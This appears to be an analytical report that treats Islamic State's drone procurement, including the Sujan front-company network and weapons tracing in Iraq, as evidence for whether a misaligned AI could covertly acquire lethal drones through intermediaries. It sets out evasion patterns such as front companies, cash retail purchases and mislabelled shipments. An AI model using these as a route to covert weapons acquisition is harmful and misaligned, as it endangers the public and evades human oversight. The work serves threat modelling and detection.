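# Non-state drone campaigns as a guide to how a hostile AI might covertly acquire lethal drones

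## The question and the background it needs

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. Since 2014, several armed groups with no aircraft industry of their own have made weapons from drones and parts bought at least partly on civilian markets. They are Islamic State in Iraq and Syria (most visibly during the battle for Mosul), the Houthi movement in Yemen, and criminal organisations in Mexico and Colombia. Their record bears on the newer question of whether a misaligned AI, with limited money and no body, could obtain lethal drones through people without anyone noticing.

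A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. This is close to common usage. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system misaligned when it pursues unintended objectives, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) applies the word to goals, and hence actions, that deviate from what developers or deployers meant. Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might still keep such a system under control. The question therefore assumes that a system has unintended aims, that supervision has failed to catch them, and that the system has access to some money and a network.

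An AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, email or a payment account, can compare prices and write to suppliers, but it cannot sign for a parcel or carry a crate. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude models, notes in passing that language models write software but cannot yet make airframes, and that access to materials and manufacturing equipment is still a constraint. A hostile AI would therefore need an intermediary for every physical step. An intermediary is a person or firm that buys, ships, builds or operates something for someone else, knowingly or not. Intermediaries who do not know the purpose may still find the job odd and report it, and those who do know are witnesses whom police can question.

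### What is on record

As of early October 2026, there is no public record of an AI system acquiring a lethal drone for its own purposes. In the nearest cases, people used AI for theirs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and conventional weapons are one of the seven areas of harm it covers. The Next Web's article *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* listed six weapons cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Russian cases included freelancers working on an autonomous swarm of attack drones.

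One case in Anthropic's account is a procurement operation that served Russian government and defence customers and used Claude, together with browser automation agents, to run its back office. They collected prices for roughly 40 items per tender, looked for suppliers in several countries and drafted shipping correspondence. Anthropic found this activity hard to recognise because a request for a quote or a supplier search looks mundane on its own. It banned the account, added monitoring for attempts to open new ones and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. The case is good evidence that AI agents can do much of a procurement clerk's work, but weak evidence about an AI acting alone, because people chose the goods, held the contracts and dealt with the customers. Agents with more freedom have also bought things, though nothing of this kind. One that ran an office kiosk ordered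 a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*.

The theoretical literature does little to fill the gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path on which an AI builds drones, but it takes the path from a fictitious scenario about a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, and notes that work on sudden loss of control tends to produce few concrete scenarios. An AI of modest means that has to find and pay strangers is a different case, and ordinary evidence about smuggling and procurement is somewhat useful for studying it.

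It is also uncertain whether an AI would attempt anything like this. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that threat models connect with loss of control. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole capability, and had findings that would hold outside the experiment. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception and persuasion, which matter most for a system that must work through people, both received this grade. On autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running elsewhere, the two available studies had opposing results. No study scored high on realism. The systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, at least a generation behind the frontier, so the results cannot set an upper limit on what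 later systems might do.

### Why armed groups serve as evidence

There are no direct cases to study, so the armed groups are the best available stand-in. Like a hostile AI, they had no arms industry and could not openly order from a defence manufacturer. They bought goods that hobbyists, farmers and film crews also buy, often through other people, and had reason to hide what the goods were for. Investigators have reconstructed much of how the buying worked from evidence such as captured paperwork, wrecked drones and court files.

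The groups differ in how much outside help they had. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) identifies the Lebanese group Hezbollah as the first insurgent organisation known to have set up a drone programme, and it did so with significant Iranian support. It flew a drone over northern Israel in 2004, years before capable consumer models existed. Iran has also backed the Houthis. Islamic State had no such patron and relied on commercial drones, so its purchasing is the closer parallel for an AI without a state sponsor, although Islamic State held cities and an AI would not.

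The evidence is also biased, because most of what is known about successful drone campaigns comes from war zones, where a group may not need to hide its workshop from the local police. Terrorism in general is concentrated in such places too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites editions of the Global Terrorism Index in which countries in conflict account for about nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98 per cent of the deaths. Plots in countries at peace are a fairer test of whether a group can keep its work secret, but they are fewer and smaller.

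### Three kinds of drone

A commercial quadcopter is a four-rotor drone sold to the public, usually for photography. It holds itself steady in the air, and a beginner can learn to fly it within hours. Armed groups have used quadcopters to watch enemies, film propaganda and drop small munitions. After dropping a munition, the drone can return and fly again.

An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, fast drone that the pilot flies through a live camera view. FPV drones come from hobby racing, can reach about 160 kilometres an hour, and take more practice to fly than a standard camera drone. In the war in Ukraine, they became the most common short-range attack drones on both sides.

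A one-way attack drone carries its explosive to the target and is destroyed in the strike. Most armed FPV drones are too, so the categories overlap, but the term usually refers to larger, long-range, fixed-wing aircraft. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed.

| Kind | Typical range | Typical payload | Typical price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial quadcopter | A few kilometres from the operator | Up to about a kilogram | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars |
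| FPV drone | Several kilometres, with about 15 minutes of flight | About a kilogram | About $500 |
| One-way attack drone (long-range) | Hundreds of kilometres, over 2,000 for some models | Tens of kilograms | Tens of thousands of dollars |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and drone models vary widely. The FPV figures for price, payload and flight time come from Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. He also reports that 75 per cent of some types of drone never reach their targets. At that rate, a campaign uses four aircraft for each one that arrives. The price of the aircraft does not include the munition, the pilot or the test flights.

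The difference in scale matters more for detection than the difference in price. Buying one quadcopter is unremarkable, but a long-range one-way attack drone needs an engine, navigation equipment, a workshop and somewhere to test it, so building one involves more suppliers and more people who might talk.

### What every campaign needed

Every campaign needed money, buyers, airframes, munitions, a place to work, trained operators and time. The list is useful only for comparing cases. It does not give an order of events, and a group with plenty of one item can still fail because it lacks another.

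Someone has to pay the seller, and the buyers are usually intermediaries. Some work behind a front company, a registered business used to hide who is really buying or paying. The airframes and most of their parts are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, so a seller can rarely judge a sale by the item alone. Compliance staff therefore look for a red flag, an odd feature of an order, payment or delivery that justifies further checks. For some exports, the authorities carry out an end-use check, which verifies who will use the goods and for what.

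States restrict the sale of military explosives far more tightly than the sale of drones, and groups without captured stocks have turned to explosive precursors, legally sold chemicals from which explosives can be made. Munitions may therefore be a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that most routes pass through and where disruption does the most harm. Investigators can also use component tracing, which means following serial and lot numbers from a recovered weapon back through its sellers. This can expose a buyer long after the sale.

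The remaining needs are harder to buy. A group can get a place to work and much of the time it needs from a safe haven, which is territory where it can store, build and test weapons with little risk of a raid. Operators also need practice. Kempkey and colleagues stress that people in conflict zones gain tacit knowledge they could not download, including how equipment behaves under real conditions and how to fit it into existing tactics.

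Their analysis of AI-assisted attacks supports the emphasis on material needs. They argue that an attacker who has help with planning must still acquire materials, build a device and deploy it undetected, and that decades of freely available manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks. They judge that AI-assisted planning is unlikely to make attacks more severe in the near term. They call this a realistic possibility for later systems, because agents with access to procurement platforms and robotics could make plans easier to carry out. They hold both judgements with moderate confidence and regard deployment as the stage where agents are least developed.

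### The argument that drones could become weapons of mass destruction

In July 2026 Choussat argued in the online magazine *AI Frontiers* that small autonomous drones could soon threaten whole cities, and that this would require hardly any new technology. Armies still use human pilots, he reasons, because somebody has to tell enemies from friends, see through decoys and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. An attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately needs little of that judgement. The other abilities, such as finding a way through a building, already exist in separate systems, so the remaining work is to combine them cheaply.

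He is just as pessimistic about defence. Jamming interrupts the link between drone and pilot, which an autonomous drone doesn't have. Interceptors can cost more than the small drones they shoot down. Nets and directed-energy weapons protect particular places, but covering a residential city with them would be much harder. He also sees no clear point at which to stop production, because the components are ordinary consumer electronics and the finished drones have legitimate uses. He concludes that governments should invest in non-proliferation and defence now, while such measures can still work.

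The claim that no new technology is needed is somewhat stronger than the essay supports. Choussat calls the technology ready "or very nearly" so, and elsewhere says it may take 5, 10 or 15 years for cheap swarms to become universally available. He expects rogue states to gain the most from such weapons and treats terrorist groups as possible recipients, through smuggling or state sponsorship. He does not consider a misaligned AI as a buyer.

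Some readers of the essay objected that a non-state group could not deliver such a weapon even if it could build one. The group would have no missiles or large aircraft that could get past air defences, so it would have to send the weapon as cargo, and most states already control the goods crossing their borders reasonably well. A shipment big enough to threaten a city would be bulky and would probably cost millions of dollars. After the first seizure, another attempt would be less likely to succeed, since governments would tighten inspections and might strike the group responsible. A second objection was that the weapon would be hard to develop, because it needs repeated testing, which is difficult to keep secret, and terrorist groups are short of first-rate engineers.

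The objection about cargo is persuasive for thousands of drones but much less so for the few that a covert buyer with little money would acquire. It also loses force if a group assembles its weapons in the country where it means to use them, because no finished weapon then crosses a border. Detection would then fall to drone and chemical sellers, payment processors and the security services rather than to customs officers. The security services have a good record against domestic groups when the plot requires several people to coordinate.

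## Islamic State's drones in Iraq and Syria, 2014 to 2017

Islamic State declared a caliphate in June 2014 and held large parts of Iraq and Syria, including Mosul and Raqqa. It had workshops on its own territory, but getting drones and parts was difficult because most of those it wanted were sold abroad. The fullest public account of how it obtained them is *The Islamic State and Drones* (2018) by Don Rassler of the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US Military Academy. The paper draws on court records, press reports from several countries and interviews with weapons investigators.

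### From reconnaissance to bombing

At first, Islamic State used drones mainly to watch. It filmed battles for propaganda and corrected the aim of its mortars and rockets. In Mosul, drone operators guided suicide drivers through the streets by radio or phone. According to Bangor Daily News' *Use of weaponized drones by ISIS spurs terrorism fears* (2017), about two years passed between the group's first surveillance flights with shop-bought drones and a serious effort to kill with them.

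Kurdish forces reported an attempted drone bomb in December 2015, but the first deaths came in October 2016. Kurdish fighters in Iraq brought down a small drone and took it back to their base to examine it, and a bomb hidden inside killed two of them. International Review's *Islamic State's Armed Drone Program* adds that the explosion wounded two French soldiers and that two other attempts that month had failed. The trick depended on surprise, so it was unlikely to work often.

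Dropping munitions from drones was a more lasting method. The US military reported on 12 January 2017 that quadcopters were bombing Iraqi troops in Mosul. On 24 January the group's media office for Nineveh province released a video, "The Knights of the Dawawin", showing nearly a dozen such strikes on people and vehicles. Its editors had a strong incentive to leave out the misses and the drones that Iraqi troops shot down.

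Rassler places the peak in the spring of 2017, during the fight for Mosul, and gives a rate of 60 to more than 100 bombing attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. But the two articles he cites for the rate appeared in February, so treating it as an estimate for early 2017 is safer than treating it as a count for the spring. In June, a soldier near Raqqa told French journalists that two or three drones flew over his sector every day and bombed it 15 or 16 times. If that was typical of even one front, the monthly figures are far too low.

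By September the campaign had almost stopped. Hennigan (2017), in *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead*, reported that US-backed fighters had seen the group's small drones seven times that month. That figure counts sightings, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 100 attacks. January 2017 is a better baseline, because the US-led coalition was then observing about one drone a day. Sightings had therefore fallen by roughly three-quarters from their level before the peak.

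### Seventy drones and about a dozen deaths

General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said in May 2017 that Islamic State had flown 70 drones within 24 hours early that year. At one point 12 were overhead together, and the Iraqi advance "nearly came to a screeching halt". His side could only shoot back with rifles and machine guns. The Pentagon started a $700 million crash programme, and contractors tested lasers and nets at a missile range in New Mexico, according to *Pentagon tests technology to fight ISIS drones* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017). Many people expected the armed drone to become "the next improvised explosive device", according to *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones* (Brown, Askonas and Allen, 2020).

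Drone bombs killed far fewer people than this reaction would suggest. Military officials believed they had killed more than a dozen over the whole campaign. Even at the lower rate of 60 attacks a month, there would have been 180 in three months, so the great majority killed nobody. Defense One's *The Pentagon's IED-Hunters Have a New Target* (2017) judged drones far less dangerous to US troops than roadside bombs had been.

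The official estimate is probably too low. Military officials may not have heard of every civilian who died in a besieged city. A surgeon in Mosul said in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day, which is hard to reconcile with Rassler's figure of dozens wounded. The estimate also leaves out people killed by the car bombs and mortars that drones helped to aim. But Islamic State's own casualty claims were almost certainly inflated, and even if the true toll was several times the official one, it was small compared with the other losses in the battle for Mosul.

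Thomas was worried about control of the air, and the drones did affect it. Troops who had assumed that anything overhead was friendly had to start watching the sky, and one resident of Mosul described checking it every second before leaving the house. The 70 drones need not all have been armed to cause this, since soldiers could not easily tell an armed drone from a camera drone. Islamic State also spent far less than the United States. Financial papers from Mosul recorded spending of thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the American response cost hundreds of millions.

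### An air unit with paperwork

In *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* (2017), Rassler, al-`Ubaydi and Mironova analysed 21 papers from a former Islamic State building near Mosul University. Mironova obtained them while embedded with an Iraqi military unit. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), which published the study, counted eleven equipment lists or purchase requests, six receipts or purchase forms, two permission documents and two reports on flights. All appear to date from 2015.

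After each flight, the operator had to fill in a four-page form. He recorded the crew, place and route, completed checklists for the aircraft and tool case, and noted whether the mission had succeeded. He also ticked one of six mission types. Two were attacks, labelled "Bombing" and "Explosive Plane", which Rassler takes as a sign that planning began at least a year before the bombing did. The two completed forms recorded training flights and came from different provinces, Nineveh and Saladin, so the programme had trained pilots and a common procedure well before it killed anyone.

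Both forms carried the heading of a brigade that answered to the group's Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development. In October 2015 a provincial governor wrote to the committee asking it to give the drone unit in his province whatever it needed. The equipment was ordinary, and an industry expert told the researchers it was something a "sophisticated high schooler could put together". Several lists gave prices to the cent, so somebody probably copied them from online shops.

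Rassler believes that Islamic State also centralised drone production. He relies partly on an earlier study of the group's rockets and mortars, in which investigators found that a central authority set specifications, several factories contributed to each weapon and inspectors approved the result. The flight forms support his account of training and record-keeping. The evidence on production is thinner, and journalists who visited captured drone workshops found some far more sophisticated than others. The Mosul papers are probably a tiny fraction of the programme's paperwork. They include requests for fixed-wing airframes but none for quadcopters, which later did most of the bombing. They are good evidence of how the group managed drones in 2015, but not of how it acquired its 2017 fleet.

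Two of the fighters named in the papers came from Bangladesh, which was surprising because the Center's collection of more than 4,500 foreign fighter records contained only three Bangladeshis. The researchers acknowledged that this might be coincidence, but a Bangladeshi businessman had also directed much of the purchasing that has since come to light.

### A restaurant-software firm in Wales

Siful Haque Sujan, a computer specialist who had studied in Britain, ran a group of small technology firms with his older brother. Several traded under variations of the name IBACS, with headquarters in Wales and an office in Dhaka. One of them, Ibacstel Electronics, sold ordering and till systems to restaurants and takeaways. According to the FBI, Sujan moved to Raqqa in mid-2014 and became an IT and weapons specialist for Islamic State. From there he used the firms as front companies while some of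 their staff were still doing ordinary work.

Rassler reconstructed the purchases from evidence that US prosecutors filed against Mohamed Elshinawy, a Maryland man whom the network paid to carry out an attack. Between October 2014 and August 2015, Sujan and his associates bought drone parts, model-rocket electronics and counter-surveillance equipment from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada. *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020), by Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents and traces weapons found in war zones, adds sellers in Germany and Britain. The buyers usually paid through PayPal and sometimes by bank transfer. The payment for one order of camera-aiming equipment, about $18,000, came from the account of a car-hire firm in Istanbul. Conflict Armament Research has no evidence that the firm or its owner knew what the payment was for.

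Many of the goods went to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that Islamic State held. Several were addressed to a small mobile-phone business. One of the brothers who ran it denied knowing of Sujan or his companies.

Some orders were strange enough for a seller to notice. On 24 March 2015 Sujan bought $1,376 of drone parts from one company and repeated the order 11 times that day, sometimes under other names, for a total of more than $16,000. Rassler argues that both the repetition and the destination should have prompted questions. A limit on repeat orders to one address would have alerted a manager. Another seller cancelled an order without knowing who Sujan was, because its rules required delivery to the address on the buyer's PayPal account. Turkish authorities also held a parcel of rocket electronics and later returned it to the seller.

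In July 2015 the network registered another British company, Advance Technology Global, with invented directors. Its website advertised drones and rockets, presumably so that orders for drone and rocket parts would look less odd than they did from a seller of tills. The British company register did not verify directors' identities at the time. In 2020 it announced that the government would introduce legislation to require such checks.

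How much the people in Wales knew is still disputed. FBI documents describe staff who sent money and ordered equipment on Sujan's instructions, according to Middle East Eye's *An FBI probe, an IS plot, and a Welsh firm* (2017). Sujan's brother told the outlet that he had followed instructions and had been "completely unaware" of what Sujan was doing. A director of one of the companies also denied any part in the plot, and British prosecutors decided in 2017 not to charge him. Conflict Armament Research has no evidence that the brother necessarily knew how Sujan used his PayPal account. In 2020 a Spanish court convicted the brother of sending money for the planned attack in the United States.

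This is the closest the campaign came to remote procurement. A man in Raqqa used email and messaging to direct purchases through people in another country who may not have understood the purpose. They were his relatives and employees and were used to doing what he asked, an advantage a stranger would lack.

Investigators discovered the network through money sent for an attack rather than through its equipment orders. Hughes (2018), who attended Elshinawy's sentencing hearings, traces the case in *The Only Islamic State-Funded Plot in the U.S.* to a $1,000 transfer from Egypt in May 2015. FBI agents watched Elshinawy collect the money at a convenience store, then followed the payments back to Sujan's companies. The prosecution involved more than 300 grand jury subpoenas. In December 2015 the authorities acted in several countries within days. A coalition strike killed Sujan in Raqqa on 10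 December, and the FBI arrested Elshinawy the next day. British police arrested the company director, whom they later released, and police in Bangladesh arrested at least five people connected with the Dhaka office.

### Why the campaign outlived the arrests

The first drone deaths came ten months after these arrests, and the bombing peaked more than a year after them. Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, reports that Sujan's purchases in 2014 and 2015 were probably meant for a programme to counter the sophisticated drones that the United States flew over Syria and Iraq. If so, the arrests hurt that programme more than the one that armed the quadcopters, which may partly explain why they didn't prevent the attacks.

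The remaining members of the network may also have carried on. Sujan's brother had moved to Spain some months before the strike and set up another technology company. Spanish police alleged that he founded it to rebuild the IBACS business under a new name, with the same suppliers and contacts, and that he used it to send drones and parts to Syria. In September 2017 Danish police arrested a man on suspicion of shipping drones and infrared cameras to Islamic State, and press reports described an intermediary in Turkey who smuggled them across the border. Rassler concludes that after Sujan's death the purchases shifted towards complete commercial drones and the parts to arm them. The public record contains no quantities for this period, so the share of the 2017 fleet that came this way is unknown. The case suggests that police who close a front company should keep watching its staff and suppliers.

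Rassler infers that other supply networks existed. His main evidence is that investigators traced nine captured quadcopters to seven retailers, none of them among the nine companies in the Elshinawy case. This evidence is weak on its own, because those nine companies sold parts and specialised electronics, and a buyer who wanted finished quadcopters would naturally go to different shops. Nine aircraft is also a small sample. Rassler acknowledges that the same network may have bought the quadcopters later, or may have changed sellers to attract less attention.

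Other facts make his inference more plausible. US officials described an Islamic State unit that bought drones from websites and other sources in China, India and Turkey. One of the captured quadcopters came from an Indian website in August 2016, eight months after the arrests, so somebody was still buying. *Beyond the Buzz*, a report by the risk-intelligence company RANE, forecast in February 2017 that strikes would become less frequent because the besieged fighters in Mosul could not replace their losses. If Rassler's date for the peak is right, the group must have had either a large stock or a supply line that still worked. This is fairly good evidence that Islamic State had sources beyond the Sujan brothers, but poor evidence of how many there were or whether they were networks, because sympathisers who each bought a drone or two in ordinary shops would have left much the same evidence.

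Arrests do not explain the end of the campaign either. Spanish and Danish police made theirs on 22 September 2017, when sightings had already fallen to a handful. That summer, US aircraft had destroyed drone depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders whom officials held responsible for obtaining, arming and distributing drones. Hennigan's official sources credited the air strikes with the decline, but they spoke for the side that carried them out. Islamic State was also losing its territory, including Mosul, and the manufacturer DJI had used software to stop its drones from flying over large parts of Iraq and Syria. These changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

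Damien Spleeters, who ran Conflict Armament Research's operations in Iraq and Syria, thought bombing could not be a lasting answer. He argued that unless governments dealt with how Islamic State got its supplies, they would keep chasing one invention and one operator after another. The record is compatible with his view, because nobody is publicly known to have made a sustained effort against the quadcopter supply while the campaign was growing.

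### The jet engine that probably never ran

Islamic State also wanted bigger and faster aircraft than it could buy in shops. In August 2015 someone using the name of an invented director of Advance Technology Global bought plans for a pulsejet, a simple type of jet engine, from a US company that serves model-aircraft enthusiasts. Two years later a bomb-clearance team found a finished pulsejet, more than two metres long, in a hospital complex in west Mosul that the group had used as a weapons workshop. Its design differed from the purchased plans, so the builders must also have had help from elsewhere.

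Conflict Armament Research judged from the engine's condition that technicians may have tried and failed to start it. Its investigators had also found parts of fixed-wing aircraft with wingspans of more than three metres in workshops in Mosul and Ramadi, but no engines. They have no physical evidence that Islamic State ever built a jet-powered drone.

For a second project, in 2015, the network hired software and hardware suppliers in North America and Asia to build a camera system that could find and follow flying objects. It first told them the system was for tracking weather balloons, and later said it was for monitoring crop-spraying. Conflict Armament Research suspects that the group wanted it for an automated anti-aircraft weapon. Some suppliers became suspicious of the client and ended their contracts early, and there is no evidence that anyone completed the system.

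The group could buy plans and hire contractors, but neither gave it a working machine. Plans are of limited help to a technician whose engine will not start, and a contractor who understands a system well enough to build it is well placed to question its purpose. The group had these difficulties even though its members included a Tunisian drone developer and it asked sympathetic engineers for advice online.

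These failures are an imperfect test of what bought expertise can achieve, because a lack of time may explain them as much as a lack of knowledge. Sujan died four months after the purchase of the plans, and Islamic State lost the Mosul workshop before its technicians could try for much longer. The weapon that did work required far less time and knowledge, because most of it was a quadcopter that the manufacturer had already designed and tested.

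## Tracing captured drones back to their sellers, 2016 to 2020

To cut off a group's supplies, as Spleeters urged, governments have to know who sold what to whom. For Islamic State, much of that knowledge comes from component tracing by his organisation, Conflict Armament Research. *Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* (2016) connected more than 700 bomb components to 51 companies in 20 countries. Producers had sold the goods lawfully to regional distributors, who sold them on to smaller firms, which appeared to be the weakest link in the supply chain. Islamic State obtained some goods about a month after a lawful sale. Investigators then tried the same method on quadcopters, with less success.

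### How a trace works and where it breaks

To trace equipment captured by soldiers, field teams from Conflict Armament Research photograph each item and its markings, record the date and place, and interview the people who hold it. They also study any packing lists and cargo papers. They do not build cases on pictures from social media, which are hard to authenticate and often leave out the markings. A drone that soldiers threw away or kept for themselves never enters the record, so it cannot be traced.

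Next, the team needs an identifying number. A serial number identifies one object, such as a drone, while a lot number covers everything from one production run, such as a batch of chemical drums. A lot number leads to a single buyer only if each seller recorded which lot went to which customer. Home-built aircraft may have no useful number. Iraqi forces also captured four fixed-wing drones that users had assembled themselves, and in 2020 Conflict Armament Research had still not identified the manufacturers.

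Once investigators have a number, they send a "trace request" to the manufacturer or its government. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Industry Cooperation in Arms Supply Tracing*, a request to a manufacturer includes all the markings, photographs and context the team has gathered. Investigators ask who first received the item and work down the chain from the answer, the organisation's director explained in HuffPost UK's *This British Company Has Tracked Half A Million Illegal Weapons Fuelling Conflicts*. For a consumer drone, the chain normally runs from the manufacturer to a distributor, a retailer and then a buyer.

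Conflict Armament Research is a private organisation and cannot compel anyone to answer its trace requests. Its report *A Case For Tracing* counts 3,087 requests to governments and companies between 2015 and 2019 and 1,238 replies (40 per cent). In 30 per cent of attempted traces the records were unavailable, usually because someone had discarded them or because the company or state that held them no longer existed. These figures are a poor guide to drones because they cover weapons of every sort, many of them decades old. The quadcopters in Iraq were only a few years old, but they were hard to trace because their manufacturer did not share precise sales or export records and some sellers further down the chain had never kept any.

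Conflict Armament Research gives governments 28 days to object to a case and considers their objections before adding it to its public database. Anyone involved can also contest the account after publication. The organization contacted the companies in its 2020 study, so several of the cases below include a denial.

### Seven quadcopters and a shop in Dubai

Iraqi forces recovered the 28 quadcopters in the sample between December 2016 and September 2019. Conflict Armament Research traced seven of them to distributors: two in Kuwait, two in Singapore, and one each in Lebanon, Turkey and Uzbekistan. The organisation traces only a portion of what it documents, so it may not have tried to trace all of the other 21. Some of the seven may also be among the nine aircraft that Rassler counted, so adding the two samples together could count some aircraft twice.

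Five of the seven trails ended at the distributor. For a sixth drone, the Lebanese distributor's records listed a sale in November 2015 to an information-technology company in Baghdad, which had supposedly bought 21 drones in five consignments over about six months. The company denied buying that drone or any other. The sale was in cash, and nobody has established how the drone then reached Islamic State.

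The last trail led to a trading company in Dubai, which bought one of the captured quadcopters from a Singapore distributor in August 2016 as part of an order for 150. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research's *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2024) says that two of the captured drones went to this company. The company's owner said that a small electronics shop under the same ownership had sold all its quadcopters one at a time to walk-in customers who paid cash. The shop had not recorded names or serial numbers, and the owner said that no rule in Dubai required it to. The shop had closed by the time investigators spoke to the owner in July 2020.

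The distributor claimed to have sent the Dubai company about 100 quadcopters a month at the peak of demand, in late 2015 and 2016. Investigators could directly confirm only the August shipment. Imports into the United Arab Emirates (UAE) under the customs code on the invoice rose sharply in 2016, but that code also covers toys, so the increase only weakly supports the claim. One or two captured drones are too few to show whether the shop regularly supplied Islamic State or sold to a single customer whose drone later changed hands.

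Customs officers had little chance of noticing the trade either. When the manufacturer shipped quadcopters from Hong Kong to the Dubai company, it described them as "digital cameras" on the shipping documents. The label was plausible for drones that carry cameras, but it makes drone shipments hard to pick out in trade data. The World Customs Organization has since given drones their own entries in its international classification of goods, so an accurate declaration is now easier to make and to check.

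In May 2017 the UAE introduced individual registration for drones bought or operated there for recreation or business. A register can give investigators a name to follow up, but this one came too late for the 2016 sales. Registers are also less useful when owners don't register, which is a good reason to record serial numbers at the point of sale. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research recommend such records, and ten of the 21 governments that answered their questionnaire said they already required retailers to keep them. Participation was voluntary, so the worldwide share may be lower.

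An armed group, or a misaligned AI working through an intermediary, would probably leave a trail like the one in Dubai if it bought only a few quadcopters. Serial-number records would let investigators trace the purchase further, but mostly after someone had recovered a drone.

### The traders near the Turkish border

Islamic State's quadcopters came from scattered retail purchases, but a few bulk buyers ordered its chemicals and specialised parts directly from distributors. Many of these bulk orders involved people in the Turkish border town of Akçakale or the nearby city of Şanlıurfa. Conflict Armament Research suggests that the buying patterns differed because quadcopters were on sale almost everywhere, and because a bulk order at $1,000 to $1,500 per drone would have required a large bank transfer that investigators could follow. Tonnes of chemicals are hard to collect from ordinary shops,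 so somebody had to order them in quantity, receive them and arrange their passage across the border.

An internal Islamic State report, which Syrian opposition forces recovered in 2015, describes officials working with established smugglers at the Akçakale crossing. Investigators could not verify how the document had reached them, although its format matches that of others they have examined. Such cooperation would explain why so many unrelated goods ended up with the same few people.

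One family in Şanlıurfa bought or was sent aluminium paste, drone parts and surveillance equipment, including parcels from the IBACS network. A second family had links to fertiliser and to sorbitol, a food additive that Islamic State used in its rockets. These families were a chokepoint, but investigators do not accuse either of knowing where the goods were going or of any other wrongdoing. They note that people in such groups may buy things as a favour for relatives or friends and may never learn who wanted the goods.

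The clearest case began with more than a hundred drums of aluminium paste, which is used in paints and protective coatings but is also an explosive precursor. Investigators documented the drums between 2015 and 2017 at six Islamic State explosives sites in Iraq, all at least 70 kilometres apart. One Chinese manufacturer had produced all the drums over eight months, and every drum carried the label of the same Istanbul distributor. The distributor had no record of which customers received which lots, so the trace might have ended there.

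The distributor went through its list of everyone who had bought the paste since 2013 and picked out one order as unusual. In late 2014 or early 2015, a business in Şanlıurfa had bought six tonnes for an estimated $18,000. It was the business's only order. The business was registered as an importer and exporter of mobile phones, and its address was on the first floor of a small shopping centre, about 50 kilometres from the border.

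No lot record connects the six tonnes with the captured drums, so this is a strong lead but the trace is incomplete. The newest drums date from late January 2015, so the order can account for all of them only if it was placed towards the end of the period the distributor remembered. The distributor has since begun to track its sales by batch, which would show whether an order included the captured drums in a future case.

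The people behind the shop also dispute the story. Turkish police arrested the owner, two of his brothers and four other men in July 2015, after four months of surveillance. The men stood trial on charges including membership of an armed terrorist organisation. One brother told investigators that he had spent 17 months in prison and was released after sales records and client lists cleared him. He said he did not specifically remember the aluminium paste, denied ever selling to Islamic State, and suggested that other people might have bought goods on the shop's behalf.

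In November 2019 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two men with the same names as the shop's owner and his brother, and on a company one of them owned. Conflict Armament Research believes the listed men are a cousin and an uncle who had no part in the phone business. The listing gave two dates of birth for one of the men, the second of which was the shop owner's, and omitted the last digit of an identity number. The organisation does not know what the sanctioned company did, so the Treasury may have had separate grounds. Even so, the case is a good reason to check full identity numbers before acting on a trace.

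Investigators could trace the sorbitol further because the seller had kept batch numbers. They had found more than 100 sacks in and around Mosul, and the Turkish distributor confirmed that these came from two shipments to sister companies in Aleppo. Bank records showed two payers. One had the same name and registered address as a co-owner of a fertiliser company in Şanlıurfa, and the other lived in Akçakale. Together they had paid nearly $200,000 for 78 tonnes, which the distributor delivered to a border crossing 160 kilometres from Akçakale. The co-owner said he knew nothing of the payments and had never dealt in sorbitol. The other man acknowledged buying it for the Syrian companies but said he did not know what they wanted it for.

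According to Conflict Armament Research, companies and police might have interrupted supplies, particularly during 2015, if they had identified these traders sooner. This is plausible for bulk chemicals, but it would probably have taken more than one intervention. Both sorbitol shipments left after the arrests at the phone shop, with different payers and through a different crossing. Action against the traders would also have done little to stop the quadcopters, since none of the seven trails included these traders.

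### What sellers could have noticed

The 2020 study sorts the warning signs in these cases by their place in a transaction. The table gives the main ones.

| Part of the transaction | Red flag | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Client | First or only order | The phone shop had never bought aluminium paste before |
| Client | Goods or quantity do not fit the business | A phone dealer ordered six tonnes of an industrial chemical |
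| Client | Stated purpose changes | A camera system for tracking weather balloons became one for monitoring crop-spraying |
| Payer | No connection with the client | An Istanbul car-hire firm paid for a British company's camera equipment |
| Payer | Unexpected country | The same supplier had been told to expect the money from Britain or Hong Kong |
| Consignee | No connection with the client | A British seller of restaurant tills had a small jet engine sent to the phone shop |
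| Consignee | Sensitive location | Drone and rocket parts went to a city near Islamic State territory |
| Route | Passes through contested territory | Sorbitol for Aleppo had to cross land that Islamic State held |

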